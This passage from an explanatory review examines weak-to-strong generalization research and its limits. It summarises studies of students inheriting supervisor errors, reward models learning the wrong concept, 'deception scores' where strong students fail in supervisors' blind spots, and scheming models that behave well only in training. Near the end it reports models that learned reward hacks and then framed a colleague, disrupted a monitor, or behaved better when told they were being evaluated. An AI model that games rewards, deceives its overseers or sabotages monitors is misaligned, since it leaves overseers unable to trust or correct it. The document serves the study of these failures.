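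Read literally, this theory implies that a student with more features inherits more errors, which is the opposite of the 2023 trend. The two can be reconciled because the theory covers students that learn linearly from fixed features and, in its simplest form, assumes they have fit the labels as well as those features allow. A large language model can in principle represent almost any pattern of errors, but in a short finetuning run it will learn only the patterns that its pretraining has made easy. The same reasoning applies to imitation saliency. If pretraining has taught a model to represent human judgment well, the model will inherit human errors that it would otherwise filter out.

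### The role of pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student depends on pretraining. They took 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each copy on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later copies did better, until accuracy leveled off and fluctuated.

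Their mathematical model gives a possible explanation. In it, a student that starts from random weights cannot learn a sufficiently hard concept from the available data, even with correct labels. Pretraining can start the student close enough to the concept that training on flawed labels moves it closer, though the supervisor's bias limits how close it gets. Pretraining is not necessary in every setting, since Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear students improved on their teachers without it.

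Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could read the preference more accurately from the pretrained model. On one dataset, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation among Pythia students. This agrees with the view that weak labels elicit concepts a model already has. But the students in this experiment were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so the design partly explains their close relationship with probe accuracy.

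### Whether better models make the same mistakes

If a supervisor and student already make the same mistakes, the labels give the student little reason to change its answers. Goel and colleagues measured this overlap before training. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure corrects for that:

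similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure takes the models' probabilities into account and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across the 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. With those differences held constant, it was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

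They then compared 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Goel and colleagues warn that models may therefore gain less from each other's labels as they improve, and that AI overseers may miss the same errors as the models they check.

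This is consistent with the 2023 finding that larger students copy fewer errors. In that work, the supervisor stayed small while the student grew, and the comparison came after training. The 130 models were compared with others of similar ability, and none had learned from another's labels as part of the test. The result is most relevant to bootstrapping, where small steps keep the supervisor's accuracy close to the student's, but two capable models at adjacent steps may share mistakes that neither can correct in the other.

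## What the results imply about goals: the optimistic reading and its critics

Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging." Nearly every student outperformed its supervisor, and simple changes to training sometimes closed much of the remaining gap. The team wrote that, with much more progress, people might reliably elicit knowledge from models far more capable than themselves, at least on some important tasks. Developers could then build reward models or safety classifiers with better judgment than any person and use them to train other systems.

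This plan starts from a base model, which the team expected to be highly intelligent but to have no long-term goals of its own. Researchers would use weak human labels to elicit a concept from the model, such as whether a statement is true or whether some code contains a backdoor, rather than to give it good goals directly. In the best case, the concept would be reliable enough to serve as the reward for training an assistant. Otherwise, people could question the model by hand and use the answers to find a better method. The first system aligned this way would be one that can do alignment research, and it would then work on aligning much more capable successors.

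In an appendix, the team listed six assumptions behind the plan and said that it did not consider them valid by default. Three of them concern what models learn:

- Base models are not deceptively aligned, meaning that they do not hide goals of their own behind good behavior.
- The model has a concept such as honesty that extends to hard cases as people would want if they understood everything the model does, and this concept is natural enough to the model that training can elicit it.
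- The elicited concept stays accurate when developers train another model to score well by it, or a little of that training is enough.

The other three are that AI progress will be gradual, that moderately superhuman models can solve the rest of the problem, and that nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first. The 2023 experiments mainly provide evidence about whether the concept is natural to the model. They were designed on the assumption that base models are not deceptive, and they did not test whether an elicited concept survives further training.

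### Tasks the models had already seen

Even the evidence on natural concepts may be too favorable, because the models had probably seen many of the benchmark tasks in pretraining. Simple science questions are common on the internet, along with people's answers. A superhuman model might instead learn whether its own code is safe through reinforcement learning, with no human examples in its training text. Burns and colleagues expected such knowledge to be harder to elicit, and acknowledged that "pretraining leakage" of the benchmark tasks could make their results overly optimistic.

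Five-example prompting worked well with the largest models, which adds to this worry. When the examples carried weak labels instead of correct ones, accuracy fell, but the largest students still did about as well as naively finetuned ones, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss usually did better than this prompting. At Burns's December 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether a model would do better by ignoring the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting without examples was competitive for the very largest models but clearly worse for smaller ones.

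The team answered the leakage objection with an image experiment that used AlexNet as the supervisor. The students had seen no category labels in pretraining, yet they recovered roughly half of the gap. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor on a task that was absent from its pretraining. However, people can recognize the categories in photographs, so the experiment does not test whether a weak supervisor can elicit knowledge that no person has.

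### From accurate labels to goals

A student model that marks answers correctly has learned to recognize correct answers. This does not establish whether a model trained on the student's judgments would try to give correct answers. The 2023 experiments did not train such a model, and none of the students acted as an agent.

Reinforcement learning could undo the benefit of an accurate reward model. Suppose a reward model scores 99 answers in 100 correctly but gives its highest score to a certain kind of wrong answer. Training an assistant to maximize that score will tend to make this kind of answer common, however rare it was in the test data. The team listed robustness to this pressure as an open question, as did Jan Leike, one of its members, in a blog post on the paper, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Even a flawless reward would not guarantee that a model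 learns the intended goal, since the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right from rewards that were always correct.

Language models can also learn the wrong concept from ordinary training data, with no weak supervisor involved. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) finetuned LLaMA models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested these reward models on different kinds of instructions, using 69 pairings of training and test data. Some of the transfer was impressive, with a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems picking the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

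Other tests distinguished following instructions from features that usually accompany it. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher in tests like this. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and they reproduced common human misconceptions.

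Clymer and colleagues compared the 30-billion-parameter reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the pretrained model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. Models trained directly on the test tasks got nearly everything right on most of them, so lack of ability does not explain the failures. The reward models seem to have learned to favor responses that resemble internet text. The plan to elicit honesty or instruction-following could fail in the same way, because the concept most natural to a model may be similar to the one its developers want but not the same.

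Larger models transferred better between dissimilar subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong concept. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the predictability rule. The models were small by current standards and differed in size by only about a factor of ten, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. They do show that the effect of scale can differ between the two kinds of test. The 2023 weak-to-strong benchmarks tested students on questions from the same datasets they had trained on, so those benchmarks are poor at detecting whether a student has learned a neighboring concept.

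Clymer and colleagues' results also give some support to elicitation. On the 15 pairings they selected as a hard benchmark, several methods that work with a model's internal representations beat ordinary finetuning, but the best of these methods was still close to chance or worse on six pairings.

### Failures the supervisor cannot see

A supervisor can give reliable labels only on questions it understands, so the student has to extend what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this separately from the problem of wrong labels by finetuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse, so wrong labels are not the only obstacle. On the language benchmarks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

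Without an answer key, such a failure would be hard to notice. When an audience member raised this problem at the 2023 talk, Burns suggested checking how many different ways of generalizing fit the training labels. If several fit but disagree about new cases, he said, people probably should not trust the result. He described this check as mostly future work.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for failures in a supervisor's blind spots. They trained a small model on 4,000 correctly labeled comparisons to judge which of two responses is less harmful. The small model then labeled 4,000 more comparisons for a larger student. One copy of the student trained only on these weak labels, and another also had a competing objective. In the "explicit conflict" version, an extra penalty pushed the student further toward the harmful response whenever it already favored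 it. In the "implicit conflict" version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples about helpfulness.

The researchers then took the test questions that the first copy got right and the second got wrong, which can be called lost answers. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 0.75. Their deception score is the share of lost answers that the strong model knows and the weak one does not:

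deception score = lost answers known only to the strong model / all lost answers

If the conflict turns 100 correct answers into wrong ones, and 30 of those are on questions that the strong model can answer but the weak model cannot, the score is 0.3. In the reward modeling experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. For a given supervisor, the score rose as the student became more capable. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models directly on preferences, without a reward model, including Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat.

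Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students detect which questions their supervisors cannot answer and give up their own correct answers to those first. But the score could be positive even if the conflict flipped answers at random. If 30% of the answers at risk were ones that only the strong model got right, random flipping would produce a score of about 0.3. That share grows as students improve, so random flipping would also make the score rise. The researchers checked this explanation with one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share, so random flipping cannot account for the whole trend.

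The explicit penalty, which has half the weight of the weak label, is another possible explanation. When a student leans toward the harmful response on a training example, the label and the penalty together pull its probability for the right response toward w / 1.5, where w is the supervisor's probability for the right response.

| Supervisor's probability (w) | Pull while the student is wrong (w / 1.5) | Result |
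|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Stays below 0.5, so the student remains wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Rises past 0.5, the penalty switches off and the error is corrected |

The dividing line is w = 0.75, the same threshold used to count the supervisor as knowing an answer. The penalty can therefore preserve errors where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no representation of what its supervisor knows.

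This calculation does not cover the implicit conflict, but any competing objective can probably override uncertain or wrong labels more easily. Yang and colleagues tried to remove this effect in the implicit case by training only on confident, correct labels. The scores did not improve, which they took as a sign of a deeper mechanism. But the filtering also removed all direct training on the questions the supervisor was unsure about, so a competing objective could still have done the most damage on those questions. They also compared students trained without any conflict to models trained on correct labels and found a similar trend, but acknowledged that they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in that comparison.

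"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what the experimenters measured. They imposed the conflict, and no test showed that a student model represented what its supervisor didn't know or exploited it. The finding still matters for oversight because developers train assistants on goals that partly conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the resulting failures occur mostly where the supervisor cannot recognize them, checking the model's work will make it look safer than it is.

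### Models that behave well only in training

A model would be deceptive in a stricter sense if it recognized that it was in training and behaved well for that reason, while pursuing some other goal. On every training example, it could give the same answers as a model with the intended goal, so no one could tell the two apart even with perfect labels. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on such scheming models, though they did not think this was fatal.

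Leike raised a similar concern in his blog post. On tasks that nobody can check, developers would be taking a "leap of faith on generalization." A superhuman model should be able to tell when they are doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to turn on them. Leike preferred to combine weak-to-strong training with other methods, since each additional cross-check makes it harder for a model to lie consistently. For example, developers could compare a model's claims with those of a copy given weak-to-strong training on human labels.

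By July 2024, Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more reserved about the results. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said he did not care much about the language benchmarks. He cared about reward modeling, where larger students had barely outperformed their weak supervisors. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but cautioned that the argument rests on an analogy and that people differ from small models.

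In the same talk, he made what he called the "bold claim" that solving elicitation would also go a long way toward solving deception. His first argument was that developers use models to reward and monitor other models. If detecting bad behavior is easier than producing it, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch an agent of similar size. This is plausible if the monitor is honest, but if it is scheming, its good scores on questions with known answers are weak evidence of what it will report when nobody can check.

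Leike also argued that a model applying all its capabilities to the assigned task would have none left for plotting. He conceded that a model could wait and misbehave only in very rare cases, but argued that it would still have to use some capacity on each task to decide whether to act. That decision could take so little capacity, however, that the model would still score within measurement noise of its strong ceiling, so a PGR near 1 would not rule out such a model.

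His last argument is more practical. Researchers who are good at elicitation could deliberately train a model to lie or to plant security flaws, then see whether their defenses catch it. The test would be useful even if elicitation does not give models good goals, since it could reveal weak defenses before they matter. Its value would still depend on how closely the trained model resembles one that became deceptive on its own.

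### What models learn from exploitable rewards

Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, come closer to the missing reinforcement learning step. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They rewarded models for passing the tests on programming problems but left three ways to pass without solving the problem.

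In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, still learned to use them under most training settings. Knowing what the developers wanted didn't prevent this, because the reward favored the hacks. Weak-to-strong finetuning differs in that the labels are right more often than not and no particular mistake is reliably rewarded.

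In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then left the hacks out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did. The table gives rates of misaligned behavior after the models had learned to cheat. The average covers several tests, including the two shown separately.

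| How the model learned of the hacks | Model | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Documents, run 1 | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents, run 2 | Olmo 7B | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents, run 1 | Olmo 32B | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents, run 2 | Olmo 32B | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

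The larger Olmo model had higher average misalignment than the smaller one when it learned of the hacks from the prompt. When it learned of them from documents, its average was lower, but it still disrupted the monitor more often. The 7-billion-parameter model's high averages are harder to interpret because a comparison model trained without the hacks also drifted toward misalignment. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, showed almost no increase in the prompted version. With so few runs and only two model families, these results show no consistent effect of size.

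Golechha and colleagues concluded that reward hacking appeared consistently but the broader misalignment did not. They also added different statements to the prompts of one cheating 32-billion-parameter model. Telling it that it was under evaluation reduced misaligned behavior more than telling it to act aligned. That would fit a model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested, but the differences and samples were small, and the researchers were not confident in the effect.
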